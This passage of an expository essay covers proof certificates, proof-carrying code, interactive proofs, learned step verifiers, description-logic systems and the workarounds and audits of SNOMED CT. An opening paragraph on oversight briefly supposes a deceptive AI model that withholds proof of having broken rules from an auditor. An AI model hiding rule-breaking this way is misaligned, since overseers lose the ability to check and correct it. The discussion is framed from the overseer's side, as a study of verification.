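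An overseer could instead keep the expressive language and approve only systems that come with a proof of safety, which is often sensible. Harrison and colleagues stress that their theorem does not rule out proving a particular system safe, and they draw a comparison with the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can always tell whether a grammar is ambiguous, but most programming languages have grammars that pass a stricter test, which guarantees that they are unambiguous. Designers accept that the test also rejects some unambiguous grammars.

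An overseer who is deciding whether to grant permission can refuse if the model doesn't supply a proof. Refusing is little help to an auditor who must report whether a system already in operation is safe, and a deceptive model won't supply a proof that it broke the rules. If the question is written in a decidable language, the auditor can compute the answer, whether it is yes or no, without the model's cooperation, provided that the computation finishes in a reasonable time. This is a good reason to restrict the language in which such questions are written, but not the language in which the model reasons.

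### How long a certificate can get

Some true statements have proofs that are too long to use. For example, the obvious proof that a propositional formula is a tautology lists every combination of truth values, and the list grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many tautologies have far shorter proofs, but perhaps not all do.

Cook and Reckhow define a proof system as any method of writing proofs that covers every tautology and whose proofs a program can check in polynomial time. They show that some proof system gives every tautology a proof of polynomial length exactly when NP equals co-NP. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate. If every tautology had a short proof, recognising tautologies would be in NP, and so would every other problem in co-NP, because each translates into a question about tautologies. Cook and Reckhow conjecture that no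 conventional proof system gives every tautology a proof of polynomial length.

The result applies to subsumption in FL, the small description language with `RESTR`, because FL can encode any such formula. Unless NP equals co-NP, some true subsumptions in FL have no short proof in any proof system. A checker that runs in time polynomial in the length of the proof can still take exponential time if the proof is exponentially long.

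The choice of rules does not matter very much among ordinary textbook systems. Cook and Reckhow prove that if two such systems use the same logical connectives, any proof in one can be translated into the other while multiplying the number of lines by at most a constant. A designer can therefore pick the rules that people find easiest to read.

Abbreviations may matter more. Cook and Reckhow also consider systems that let a proof introduce a short name for a long formula. Later names can build on earlier ones, which avoids a possible exponential growth in the length of the formulas, much as chained definitions do in a description logic. They had shown earlier that in some more restricted proof systems, the shortest proofs of some formulas grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the formula. So even if a restriction on the submitted argument blocks no conclusion, it may make the argument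 too long to submit.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

Certificates are well established in computing. For example, a satisfiability solver looks for truth values that make a propositional formula true. If it finds some, a checker substitutes them into the formula and confirms the result. If there are none, many solvers can write out a refutation. For instance, the conditions "p or q" and "not p or q" imply q whether or not p is true, which contradicts a third condition, "not q". A refutation lists derived conditions like q, each of which passes a simple test against the earlier ones, until it reaches a contradiction. The checker can be a small program even when the solver is large and complicated.

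Proof assistants such as Lean, which people and AI systems use to write formal mathematics, divide the work in a similar way. Most of the software helps the user build a proof, but only a small *kernel* can accept it. A bug elsewhere may keep a user from finishing a proof, but the kernel will still reject an invalid one.

*Proof-carrying code* applies the idea to software from a stranger. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used it to let an operating system run a program from an untrusted source. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, sets out the procedure in detail:

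- The host, which will run the program, publishes a safety policy that states which operations it allows and under what conditions.
- The producer computes from the program and the policy a single logical formula, the *verification condition*. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
- The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
- The host computes the formula again from the program it received, checks that the proof proves it, and then runs the program as often as it likes without further checks.

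The producer may have spent a long time on the proof or needed human help, but the host doesn't have to repeat that work or know who wrote the program. If someone tampers with the program or the proof in transit, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. The host has to trust only its own checking software and policy.

Trusting the policy is a large assumption, as Necula's main example illustrates. The program is a short piece of hand-optimised machine code that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires it to read only permitted memory locations and, if it finishes, to return an integer, but not necessarily the correct sum. A program that always returned zero would satisfy the policy, and so would one that looped for ever without touching forbidden memory. This is fine for a host that only wants to protect its memory. But a valid proof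 isn't evidence that the sum is right, and a better checker wouldn't change that, because the policy omits that requirement.

### Convincing a verifier by answering questions

A verifier who can ask questions can check claims for which nobody knows a short written proof. *Interactive proofs*, a chapter of a computer science textbook, introduces the idea with a taste test. Marla says that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. Arthur secretly tosses a coin to decide which drink goes in which cup, and Marla tells him which is which. If she can't taste the difference, her chance of being right fifty times in a row is about one in a quadrillion.

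Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, apply the same trick to graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one gives the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by presenting the relabelling. To test a claim that they are not isomorphic, the verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are, the shuffled graph contains no clue and the prover is right only half the time, so the chance of twenty correct answers in a row is less than one in a million. When the paper appeared, nobody knew an efficient way to write down a proof that two graphs are not isomorphic.

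The verifier's coin tosses are essential. If the prover could predict every question, it could write down the whole exchange in advance, and that transcript would be an ordinary certificate.

With enough rounds, a prover can even convince a verifier of how many combinations of truth values make a formula true. If the number is zero, the negation of the formula is a tautology. The method turns logic into arithmetic by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and adding up its value over all four combinations gives 3, the number of combinations that make it true. The verifier can confirm this total without doing the addition:

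1. The prover sends the expression 1 + x, supposedly the total over both values of y. The verifier sets x to 0 and to 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The prover's expression gives 6, which the prover must now justify.
3. The prover sends 5 − 4y, supposedly the value of the original expression when x is 5. Setting y to 0 and to 1 gives 5 and 1, which add up to 6 as they should.
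4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 2, and gets −3. It then works out the original expression directly, 5 + 2 − 10, and also gets −3, so it accepts.

A prover who falsely claimed a total of 4 would have to start by sending a wrong expression, such as 1 + 2x. This agrees with the correct expression, 1 + x, only when x is 0. When x is 5, it gives 11 instead of 6, so the prover has to defend that false value in the next round, and the verifier catches the error when it evaluates the original expression. In the full protocol, the verifier picks from a very large range of numbers, so it is unlikely to pick one where the wrong and correct expressions agree. A formula with n basic statements takes n rounds, even though it has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false.

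*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) extended this to every problem that a program can solve with polynomial memory, including subsumption in FL, and in ALC without axioms. A weak verifier can therefore, in principle, check a "yes" or "no" answer to any such question without a short certificate.

However, the prover may need exponential time to answer, and the claim still has to be in a formal language. The record of the exchange can also be useless to an auditor. In the graph protocol, anyone could forge a perfect log by shuffling a graph and writing down the correct answer, so the log is evidence only to someone who trusts that the questions were secret and random. And even a valid proof that a model's answer is right may not show an overseer why the model reached it. Goldreich and colleagues show that, if secure encryption exists, every statement with a short certificate also has a *zero-knowledge*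 proof, which convinces the verifier that the statement is true and reveals nothing else.

### Learning to check steps written in prose

Most of a model's reasoning is in ordinary language, where no formal checker applies. Developers therefore train other models to judge it step by step. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) work out what such a learned verifier could guarantee.

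In this model, the verifier reads a problem and a solution and names the first faulty step, or reports that there is none. A perfect judge, such as a human expert, then reveals the correct answer. The verifier makes a *soundness mistake* if it names a step too late or misses the fault, and so accepts a bad step. It makes a *completeness mistake* if it names a step too early, and so rejects a good one. It learns by eliminating candidates from a known collection of verifiers, one of which always agrees with the judge.

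Insisting on perfect soundness can make a learner reject many good solutions. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate checkers, each of which rejects exactly one solution, and no two reject the same one. A learner that must never accept a bad solution has to reject every solution that any remaining candidate rejects, so it may wrongly reject 999 good ones before it finishes. If it is allowed one soundness mistake, it can accept everything until the bad solution turns up, and it makes no other mistakes. For any collection of 1,000 candidates, a learner that follows the majority of those remaining makes at most nine mistakes, but it can't control whether it wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects.

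Balcan and colleagues then use the verifier to improve a weak model. Suppose the model has at least a 50% chance of getting the next step right whenever all the steps so far are correct. On a problem with 20 steps, its chance of getting them all right may be as low as one in a million. If a reliable verifier checks each step and the model tries again after every rejection, 16 attempts per step are enough to complete the solution more than 99% of the time. The method also works with several models, as long as at least one is good enough at each step.

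The combined system returns either a solution or "I don't know". The chance of a wrong solution is at most the verifier's soundness error, and completeness mistakes mostly make the system answer "I don't know" more often. An overseer who prefers no answer to a wrong one can therefore concentrate on soundness.

The verifier has to learn from solutions that its own verdicts have shaped. Balcan and colleagues construct a model that starts proposing an unfamiliar bad step after the verifier wrongly rejects a good one. A verifier trained only on exchanges with a perfect judge would never have seen that bad step and might accept it. The guarantee for the combined system also assumes that the steps come from the same models, and the problems from the same source, in training and in use. It therefore doesn't automatically apply when a developer swaps in a new model.

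The assumption of a perfect judge is the hardest to meet. The judge has to name the first faulty step, and the physics annotators in the study by Yeadon and colleagues often disagreed about which step that was. Balcan and colleagues leave noisy human feedback as an open problem and warn that their algorithms may take too much computation to run. With a formal language, a proof checker could serve as the judge and never mislabel an inference. But Balcan and colleagues turned to learned verifiers because formal verification doesn't extend directly to many of the areas in which people use language models.

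## How restricted description-logic systems fared in use

A formal checker is useful only after someone has expressed the subject in a formal language. From 1984 to about 2002, builders and users of description-logic systems tried to do this for medicine, transmission equipment and large computer programs, using languages that restricted what they could express. Their experience shows how these restrictions hindered practical work.

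The designers made different trade-offs. Baader and colleagues describe CLASSIC as a small language with a reasoner (the program that works out what follows) intended to find every valid conclusion. LOOM and BACK offered more constructs but missed some conclusions. KRIS, and later FaCT and RACER, offered many constructs and complete reasoning, but could take far too long to answer a hard question.

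### The restricted language thesis

The case for restriction got its clearest statement from two of its critics. Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, reconstructed it from the work of Levesque and Brachman as three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can depend on a general-purpose system only if its inferences are sound and complete. In particular, it must classify definitions soundly and completely.
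2. A general-purpose system must answer quickly enough for the most critical applications.
3. The speed of classification should determine the design of the language, because classification is the most expensive operation that most such systems offer and amounts to full logical inference.
4. Designers of general-purpose systems should therefore leave out any construct that makes correct classification take more than polynomial time, or otherwise unacceptably long, in the worst case.

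They named the conclusion the *restricted language thesis*. Levesque and Brachman had rejected relying on good average speed, along with two other ways to get fast answers. One was to use parallel computers, which can't guarantee a fast answer in the worst case either. The other was to let the program miss some conclusions, but then its users can no longer assume that it treats a definition as they intended.

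Doyle and Patil objected to calling restricted languages "general-purpose". They argued that a language too weak to define common concepts isn't general-purpose, so the restriction defeats its own aim. They didn't dispute that reasoning in rich languages can be very slow in the worst case.

### What NIKL's users could not define

Most of their evidence came from NIKL, the successor of KL-ONE. Its users could join concepts with "and", count the fillers of a role and limit what kind of thing fills it. They had no "or" and no "not", and a definition could not refer to itself. This put many ordinary concepts out of reach, including these:

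- A *legally employable person* in the United States is someone of employable age who is a citizen or a legal immigrant. The definition needs "or".
- *Essential hypertension* is high blood pressure that does not come from any of the known causes, of which Doyle and Patil list seven. The definition needs "not".
- A person is *at risk for infection* if they are in contact with someone who is infected or at risk. The definition refers to itself.

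Doyle and Patil wrote each of these examples in a few lines of logic. They did not prove that NIKL could not express them, but most rely on constructs that its designers had deliberately left out.

Even first-order logic doesn't quite capture the infection example. The formula is also true in a world where two healthy people meet only each other and both count as at risk, each because the other does. To exclude this, a designer has to add a rule for interpreting circular definitions, and Baader and colleagues describe more than one such rule. A richer language would have let NIKL's users write the definition, but it could still have meant something slightly different from what they intended.

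A user who can't define a concept can enter it as a *primitive*, a name without a full definition. The classifier cannot work out which concepts belong under a primitive. For example, if `legally-employable-person` is a primitive, the classifier won't place "citizen aged 30" below it unless someone states the connection by hand.

Some primitives are unavoidable because nobody can list exact conditions for a concept like "cat". The classifier therefore won't recognise even a very detailed description of a cat unless the description includes the term `cat`. Doyle and Patil call a primitive "fake" if only the limits of the language prevent a definition. When researchers rewrote ABEL, Patil's program for diagnosing acid-base and electrolyte disorders, in NIKL, they found that the classifier could handle fewer than a third of its concepts. This figure overstates the damage from the restriction,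 because some of the concepts the classifier couldn't handle were like "cat", and a richer language wouldn't have helped with those.

NIKL users could declare that two concepts have no members in common and that together they cover a broader concept, but these declarations were not an adequate substitute for "not" because the classifier did not use them when it compared definitions. Suppose a user entered `HAPPY` as a primitive kind of `EMOTIONAL-STATE` and used the two declarations to define `UNHAPPY` as every other emotional state. Without the declarations, the definition of `UNHAPPY` was just "an emotional state", so the classifier would merge it with `EMOTIONAL-STATE`. `HAPPY` would then be classified as a kind of `UNHAPPY`.

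This is worse than a missing construct. A user who can't find "not" in the manual at least knows about the problem, but the user who wrote these declarations had good reason to think the system had recorded the difference.

Other users stored what they needed outside the formal language. NIKL let them attach arbitrary data to a concept. The classifier ignored this data too, and each team devised its own conventions for using it. Before the move to NIKL, ABEL shared a notion of causality and a program for generating English text with XPLAIN, a program that explained treatment with the drug digitalis. The NIKL versions were incompatible because the people who translated them had invented different ways to record causes. An auditor who read only the formal definitions in the new ABEL would have missed much of the causal knowledge behind its diagnoses. Smoliar and Swartout, who also worked with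 NIKL, found the workarounds so burdensome that they developed a more expressive language.

NIKL is an imperfect test of the thesis, though. Its designers built the language around an existing classifier that was fast but missed some conclusions, rather than choosing constructs that would make classification tractable, and subsumption in NIKL later turned out to be undecidable. Its users therefore had to work within a restricted language without getting the guarantee that was supposed to justify the restriction. But a language that satisfied the thesis would have had to be even more restricted, and essential hypertension would still have been undefinable in it.

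Doyle and Patil report that NIKL's incompleteness did not seem to matter in practical applications, and that its classifier responded quickly despite an exponential worst case. They attribute the speed to the many primitives, which left the classifier little to search. NIKL's speed is therefore poor evidence that a richer language would also have been fast. With "or" and "not", users could have defined many of the concepts that NIKL forced them to treat as primitive, which would have given the classifier more to search.

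### Judging an inference by its usefulness

Doyle and Patil proposed giving users a fully expressive language and accepting that the classifier would miss some conclusions. Users could supply the missing conclusions themselves, sometimes for a whole class of cases. For example, a disease of the nephrons is a kidney disease because nephrons are parts of the kidney. Under their proposal, a user could state once that a disease of a part is also a disease of the whole organ, and the classifier would apply the rule everywhere.

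They also wanted the classifier to use facts as well as definitions, which Brachman and Levesque had insisted on keeping apart. Doctors can treat acute glomerulonephritis, a kidney disease, but being treatable isn't part of its definition. A classifier that uses only definitions won't place it under "treatable disease".

A restricted language, EL, eventually met the request about nephrons. The requested rule has the same form as the axiom about regions in EL, which stays tractable with such rules. A different small language would therefore have met the need in 1991, although such rules then seemed to require a large one.

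Doyle and Patil wanted to judge a system by its *expected utility*, the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Suppose a hospital's software needs answers to 1,000 questions. In a small language it can express 600 of them, and it answers each of those within a second. In a rich language it can express all 1,000 but answers only 950 in time. The rich language is better if a missing answer means a phone call to a specialist, but it may be far worse if a late answer can stop a ventilator. A designer who looks only at worst-case time will choose the small language in both cases.

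Doyle and Patil said that critical applications like the ventilator were rare in artificial intelligence and needed their own design rules. They also questioned Levesque and Brachman's assumption that a program would wait helplessly for the answer to a slow query, since most computers have a key for aborting a calculation.

Designers did not have to ban every construct that could make classification intractable. English sentences become incomprehensible after three or four levels of nested clauses, but this is no reason to ban the first level. Similarly, designers might keep classification tractable by allowing only a few short "or" conditions.

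The proposal was much less specific about how a system should determine an answer's value to its user. Doyle and Patil compared the ideal system to a librarian, who can say that a request will take a while and ask whether the reader wants to wait. They acknowledged in an addendum that they were not offering a method for computing such responses.

### How a missed conclusion can become a wrong one

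LOOM's developers also defended incompleteness, arguing that users would need the difficult features anyway and that it was better to build them into one system than to have each application add its own. Baader and colleagues add that a complete reasoner that runs out of time may report nothing, while an incomplete one may still find some of the contradictions in a set of definitions.

Some of LOOM's features used the absence of a conclusion as a premise, so a missed inference could put a false statement into the records. Users could not prevent this just by remembering not to trust a "no". Baader and colleagues give an abstract example, which can be made concrete with a panel that must include an employee, an outside lawyer and an outside accountant. The records name one member. A user tells LOOM to assume that the panel has no more members than necessary, so LOOM works out the minimum.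 The correct minimum is two, because the lawyer may also be the accountant but no employee is an outsider. If LOOM fails to infer that no employee is an outsider, it may arrive at a minimum of one and record that the panel has at most one member, which contradicts the requirements.

Borgida and Patel-Schneider, in *A Semantics and Complete Algorithm for Subsumption in the CLASSIC Description Logic*, object more generally to the tolerance that Doyle and Patil recommended, because anyone who builds software on a reasoner needs to know which inferences it makes, and calling it "incomplete" doesn't tell them. They also object to complete reasoners for rich languages, because nobody can predict when one will run indefinitely.

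### CLASSIC and its many Arctics

CLASSIC, developed at AT&T, was the most significant attempt to make a small language practical. Its designers chose constructs that allow fast reasoning even when combined. Comparing chains of roles had made subsumption undecidable in KL-ONE, so they limited such comparisons to roles with exactly one filler instead of removing them. A user could still define a game in which the coach is the captain's father. When descriptions contain no named individuals, the time to compare two of them grows roughly as the square of their length.

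Named individuals caused more trouble. Users wanted to write that a student's year is 1, 2, 3 or 4, or that a traveller's destination is the Arctic or the Antarctic. Lists of numbers cause no difficulty, but lists of places cause the same difficulties as "or", because places have properties of their own.

Borgida and Patel-Schneider give an example of a conclusion that CLASSIC missed because it didn't reason by cases. Jaded travellers want to visit only the Arctic and the Antarctic, and only where there are penguins. Someone who has forgotten which region is which records that each pole is in one of the two regions, and that the South Pole's region has penguins and the North Pole's doesn't. Exactly one of the regions must then have penguins, so a jaded traveller wants to visit at most one place.

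Borgida and Patel-Schneider responded by giving the language a slightly different meaning. Under it, the name "Arctic" stands for a set of things, and each use of the name may refer to a different member. There could be one Arctic with penguins and another without, and likewise for the Antarctic. A jaded traveller might then want to visit two places, so CLASSIC is right not to rule this out. They prove that CLASSIC's subsumption program finds every conclusion that follows under this meaning.

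With this meaning, a CLASSIC user could determine in advance whether the system would draw a given conclusion, which a LOOM user could not. The choice may look like changing the standard to suit the program, since its designers fitted the meaning to a program that already existed. Some of the lost conclusions are also very simple. For example, if something is located in the Arctic and originates in the Arctic, it no longer follows that it is located where it originates.

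Having a proof of the claim also mattered, because keeping a language small does not by itself make its reasoner correct, as Nebel's result about KANDOR had shown. The same result refuted a similar claim about another system, CANDIDE.

CLASSIC was the fastest description-logic system in tests published in 1992, and AT&T used it successfully to configure transmission equipment with thousands of parts, where one decision could have hundreds of consequences. Configuration suits a small language because much of the work consists of listing components and the limits on how they fit together. CLASSIC was harder to use for other applications, and Baader and colleagues report that users often wanted more expressive power.

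CLASSIC let users write tests in an ordinary programming language for concepts that its own language couldn't define, such as prime numbers. The classifier treated these tests as black boxes, so CLASSIC's guarantee covered the formal descriptions but not the code that users had added.

People also struggled to understand CLASSIC's conclusions, even though the language was small. A long chain of simple inferences could puzzle experts in description logic if they didn't know the equipment being configured. The developers added a facility that justified each conclusion by a series of rules. For example, if every person is a mammal, then anything whose children are all persons is also something whose children are all mammals. The developers went through the help-desk logs for one family of configuration programs to find out which inferences people asked about most.

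These explanations were proofs that the conclusion followed. They did not reproduce the program's steps, because a record of those steps would have been very long and full of programming details.

LaSSIE, another AT&T system, helped programmers find their way around a large body of code by linking the code to concepts such as "generate a dial tone". Users liked it, but it failed because the code changed constantly and keeping the concepts up to date proved too difficult. This had little to do with expressive power, since someone would have had to update the concepts in a richer language too.

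### Fast answers despite terrible worst cases

Some researchers refused to give up either expressive power or completeness. KRIS, an early system that kept both, performed comparably to other systems of the early 1990s on some tests, but it followed the procedures from theoretical proofs fairly directly and was too slow for many applications.

FaCT, which appeared in the late 1990s, was much faster. Its language has "and", "or", "not", "some", "all" and general axioms. A user can define legally employable persons and essential hypertension directly, and also write the circular statement about infection. Reasoning in this language takes at least exponential time in the worst case.

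To test whether one concept subsumes another, FaCT tries to construct an example of the second that is not an example of the first. At each "or", it picks one option, and if that leads to a contradiction, it goes back and tries another. If every combination of options fails, the first concept subsumes the second.

The main realistic test used a large collection of medical definitions from GALEN, a European project. The collection contained 1,214 general axioms. If a program handles these axioms naively, each one adds a choice for every individual in the example the program is constructing, so 10 axioms and 10 individuals produce 100 choices and about 10³⁰ combinations.

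A technique called *absorption* removes most of these choices. An example is the axiom that every geometric figure with three angles has three sides. A naive program applies this axiom to every individual, including livers and patients. Absorption moves the axiom into the description of geometric figures, so that each figure must either have three sides or not have three angles. The meaning is the same, but the program makes this choice only for things it has already identified as geometric figures. Neither FaCT nor a related system called DLP could establish that the GALEN definitions were consistent without absorption, even after several weeks of processor time, but with it the check took so little time that it was hard to measure.

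*Backjumping* avoids retrying choices that played no part in a contradiction. Suppose a patient's description contains 20 independent choices and also states that the patient has a diabetic brother and that none of the patient's brothers is diabetic. An ordinary search may make all 20 choices, reach the contradiction, and then change the choices and reach it again more than a million times. A program with backjumping tracks which choices each statement depends on, so it can detect that the contradiction depends on none of the 20 and stop after the first attempt. When researchers switched backjumping off, FaCT and DLP both got stuck on single GALEN questions for weeks.

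FaCT also reused earlier results, which cut the full tests needed to classify GALEN from 122,695 to 23,492. RACER adopted all of FaCT's techniques and added reasoning about named individuals.

These systems undermine the argument that a language should be restricted because reasoning in it is slow in the worst case, at least for definitions like GALEN's. They also show that Doyle and Patil gave up completeness too readily, since FaCT kept it and dropped only the guarantee of speed. But FaCT's language was less expressive than Doyle and Patil had asked for. Its designers restricted it enough to keep every question decidable, and users still couldn't define a progressive tax schedule, which requires comparing the tax rates at every pair of incomes.

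The GALEN figures make the evidence for speed look broader than it was. Few other realistic collections were available at the time, so researchers relied heavily on artificial problems, and the results varied with the type of problem. On some sets of hand-made problems, DLP solved every problem in under a tenth of a second when it reused results, but could not finish the larger ones in 100 seconds when it did not. On randomly generated problems, reusing results was almost no help. A popular rule for choosing which "or" to try first often made FaCT much slower, because it interfered with backjumping. Baader and colleagues conclude that no complete reasoner for such a language can guarantee good performance in all cases.

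The new reasoners also lacked some conveniences. Once a user had asked the first question, adding to the definitions meant starting again. The richer languages also did not yet have explanation facilities like CLASSIC's. Baader and colleagues treat both as unfinished work, so these shortcomings may have had more to do with the age of the software than with its expressive power.

### Separating the language from the engineering

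None of these episodes was a controlled comparison of a restricted language with a richer one. The systems differed in their languages, algorithms, users and tasks. They also offered different sets of operations, which made them hard to compare.

The rewriting of ABEL comes closest to isolating the effect of the language, because the medical knowledge was supposed to stay the same. But besides lacking "or" and "not", NIKL differed from the earlier system in other ways, such as having no adequate way to represent individual cases. Doyle and Patil also describe what the translators had trouble expressing, but don't report whether the new program made worse diagnoses.

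The GALEN tests isolate the effect of the engineering. Researchers switched off one technique while keeping the definitions, the language and the rest of the program the same, and the program then ran for weeks without answering a question that had taken almost no time before. Someone who had timed a straightforward reasoner for this language in 1991 would probably have blamed the language. Some researchers did conjecture from the complexity results that expressive description logics would be of little practical use.

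Measurements of speed can go out of date within a few years, but a proof that a language cannot express something remains true on any computer. None of these projects had one team use the same medical knowledge and reasoner with and without "or" and "not", then compared the diagnoses as well as the running times. Researchers would have needed that comparison to measure the drawbacks of NIKL's restrictions.

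## Large medical ontologies and the people who read them

SNOMED CT is a vocabulary of medical terms for electronic health records. According to SNOMED International's *What is SNOMED CT?*, it has more than 360,000 concepts and is used in more than eighty countries. Computer scientists call a collection of formal definitions like this an *ontology*. SNOMED CT's editors built it in EL, the description logic with only "and" and "some", and have extended that language cautiously. Reasoning in EL is fast, so SNOMED CT shows which problems people still have writing and reading definitions when speed is not an obstacle.

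### What the editors gain

Here is the definition of an operation to remove the appendix, simplified from SNOMED International's *Concept Definitions Represented in OWL*:

`(AND procedure (SOME method excision) (SOME site appendix-structure))`

`SOME` now takes a concept as well as a role, so the last condition covers anything with at least one site that is an appendix structure. When an editor adds this definition, the classifier places the concept in the hierarchy. In *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, Baader, Schulz and colleagues contrast this with "hierarchy engineering", in which editors place each new concept by hand and easily make mistakes.

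In *Concurrent Classification of EL Ontologies* (2011), Kazakov, Krötzsch and Simančík reported that their reasoner, ELK, could classify SNOMED CT in as little as five seconds. The project's web page, *ELK Reasoner*, gives a time of under four seconds for about 300,000 concepts on a laptop. That many concepts form about 90 billion ordered pairs, so a program that tested each pair separately would need to run more than 20 billion tests a second to match that time. ELK instead uses the fact-deriving method that makes EL tractable. This is fast enough for editors to reclassify the whole vocabulary after every change.

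In 2018, SNOMED International was consulting its users about a richer language for defining clinical concepts. Its briefing paper, *Description Logic Enhancements*, gives two reasons for adding only a few features. One is that the full range of description logic would greatly increase classification times. The other is that it would make it harder for authors to define concepts correctly, which is a claim about people that complexity theory can't settle.

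### An "or" that costs nothing

The restriction hampered planned improvements to SNOMED International's definitions. In its *Executive Summary* of the same proposal, the organization acknowledged that these had been "severely limited to a number of workarounds", the outcome that Doyle and Patil had warned about.

One gap was that SNOMED CT allowed each concept only one set of defining conditions, and the classifier placed another concept below that concept only if all of those conditions held. SNOMED CT's authors wanted to define a group of diabetes concepts by either of two conditions, one about what the diabetes is due to and one about what causes it.

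General axioms make this possible without adding "or" to the language. For example, NIKL's users could not define a legally employable person. In EL, an editor can write one axiom stating that every citizen of employable age is legally employable, and another stating the same about every legal immigrant of employable age. The classifier then places both groups under legally employable people. It still can't infer that a legally employable person must be a citizen or a legal immigrant. EL stays fast because it can't express that rule, which would force the classifier to reason by cases. This limit may matter very little for sorting diseases into a hierarchy.

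### Three concepts for every body part

Parts and wholes needed a much more elaborate workaround. A finger is part of a hand and a hand is part of an upper limb, so a finger is part of an upper limb. A reasoner for plain EL cannot draw this conclusion because EL has no way to state that `part-of` is *transitive*, meaning that a part of a part is also a part of the whole.

The classifier does treat "is a" as transitive, however, and the editors used this to imitate the missing inference. Suntisrivaraporn, Baader and colleagues (2007), in *Replacing SEP-Triplets in SNOMED CT using Tractable Description Logic Operators*, explain the method. For the hand, it needs three concepts:

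- *Entire hand* covers whole hands.
- *Hand part* covers anything that is part of a hand without being a whole one, and its definition includes a `part-of` link to the entire hand.
- *Hand structure* covers both.

The finger and the upper limb get three concepts each as well. The editors then state that every finger structure is a hand part and that every hand structure is an upper limb part. This produces a chain in which each arrow means "is a":

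`entire finger → finger structure → hand part → hand structure → upper limb part`

So an entire finger is an upper limb part, and by definition every upper limb part is part of an upper limb.

The triplets also let editors choose which properties pass from a part to the whole. An injury to a finger is an injury to the hand, so editors define injuries by their location in a *structure*. Amputating a finger isn't amputating the hand, so they define amputations by an *entire* body part. An entire finger is a hand structure but not an entire hand, so a finger amputation isn't classified as a hand amputation.

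The scheme works only if every editor follows it exactly. Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues found that many triplets in SNOMED CT lacked one or two of their concepts, and that editors often used the structure concept where they meant the entire organ. Defining an amputation with the structure concept can cause the loss of a finger to be classified as the loss of an upper limb. It was also sometimes unclear whether an "is a" link stated a real generalisation or only imitated `part-of`.

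Some editors deliberately applied the scheme loosely. SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model*, a chapter of its editorial guide, gives the example of the tissue around the kidney. This tissue isn't part of the kidney, but an editor classed it as a kidney structure so that an abscess there would count as a renal abscess. The guide acknowledges that such choices have made the terminology arbitrary in places. An auditor reading the formal statement could not tell that "kidney structure" had a looser meaning here than elsewhere.

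Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues proposed replacing the triplets with a few rules about roles, including these three:

```
proper-part-of, then proper-part-of   implies   proper-part-of
has-location, then proper-part-of     implies   has-location
has-exact-location                    implies   has-location
```

The first rule makes a finger part of the upper limb. The second means that an injury located in a finger is also located in the hand. Amputations use `has-exact-location`, and no rule extends that relation from a part to the whole, so the amputation of a finger is located in the hand, but the hand is not its exact location. Editors no longer need the two extra concepts for each body part.

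EL remains tractable with role chains like these. But the triplets date from 1998, and the proof of tractability that Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues cite is from 2005, so the editors who adopted the workaround could not have looked up the better solution.

The researchers tried the new rules on SNOMED CT's anatomical concepts. The number of concepts fell from 54,380 to 18,125, and classification time fell from about 900 seconds to 19. Classification was faster even though the new language was more expressive, because it needed far fewer definitions. The speed-up over the vocabulary in actual use was probably smaller. The researchers had to complete the faulty triplets before replacing them, and the starting count seems to include the concepts they added, since it is almost exactly three times the final count. They hadn't yet tested the new rules on the whole of SNOMED CT.

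Removing the triplets is hard because other definitions refer to them. Baader, Schulz and colleagues found that preserving all the old conclusions required one more rule, under which any part of a finger, including the finger itself, counts as a *proper* part of the hand. Together with the other rules, this makes the roles depend on each other in a circle, which the full OWL 2 language forbids but the much smaller language EL⁺⁺ allows. A smaller language is therefore not always a subset of a larger one.

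SNOMED CT still has the triplets, although the problem they solved is gone. The release notes for SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) report that its staff updated and validated the file that lists them. The editorial guide warns that making `part-of` links count in definitions would require significant changes to the current model.

### Valid inferences about the wrong anatomy

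In 2011, Alan Rector, Sam Brandt and Thomas Schneider published an audit of SNOMED CT called *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*. They wanted to use SNOMED CT's hierarchy in two practical projects, so they took a published subset of concepts for recording patients' problems and examined where the classifier had placed those concepts. Whenever a placement looked wrong, they traced it to a suspect statement, changed the statement, reclassified the vocabulary and confirmed that the change had only the intended effects.

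The errors involved some of the most common conditions in medicine. SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. It did not classify myocardial infarction (a heart attack) as ischaemic heart disease, the group of conditions in which the heart gets too little blood. A classifier that works correctly can still produce such errors from the definitions and rules it is given. If a definition gives an abdominal organ as the site of diabetes, and the rules treat anything in that organ as a disease of the abdomen, the classifier will put diabetes there too. The definition of myocardial infarction was incomplete, so the classifier lacked a medical fact it needed to classify the condition correctly.

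Such errors matter because researchers use the hierarchy to find patients. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* notes that OHDSI, the largest network for observational health data, has adopted SNOMED CT as its standard vocabulary for diagnoses. A search for patients with ischaemic heart disease that used the hierarchy Rector and colleagues examined could have missed those whose records mentioned only a heart attack.

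Rector and colleagues did not recommend abandoning description logic. Most of the problems were systematic, and in many cases only a classifier made it possible to find and correct the cause. Correcting one faulty statement usually repaired similar errors throughout the vocabulary. The audit took less than three person-months, and they estimated a small team could check the whole subset thoroughly in under two years. They called their study preliminary, and it does not give an error rate for SNOMED CT as a whole.

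An earlier audit, *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* (Héja, Surján and Varga, 2008), reached a similar diagnosis by another method. It compared SNOMED CT's structure with DOLCE, a general scheme of the most basic categories of things. It found errors in the hierarchy and many "is a" links mixed up with other relations, mostly `part-of`, which the triplets make easy to confuse with "is a".

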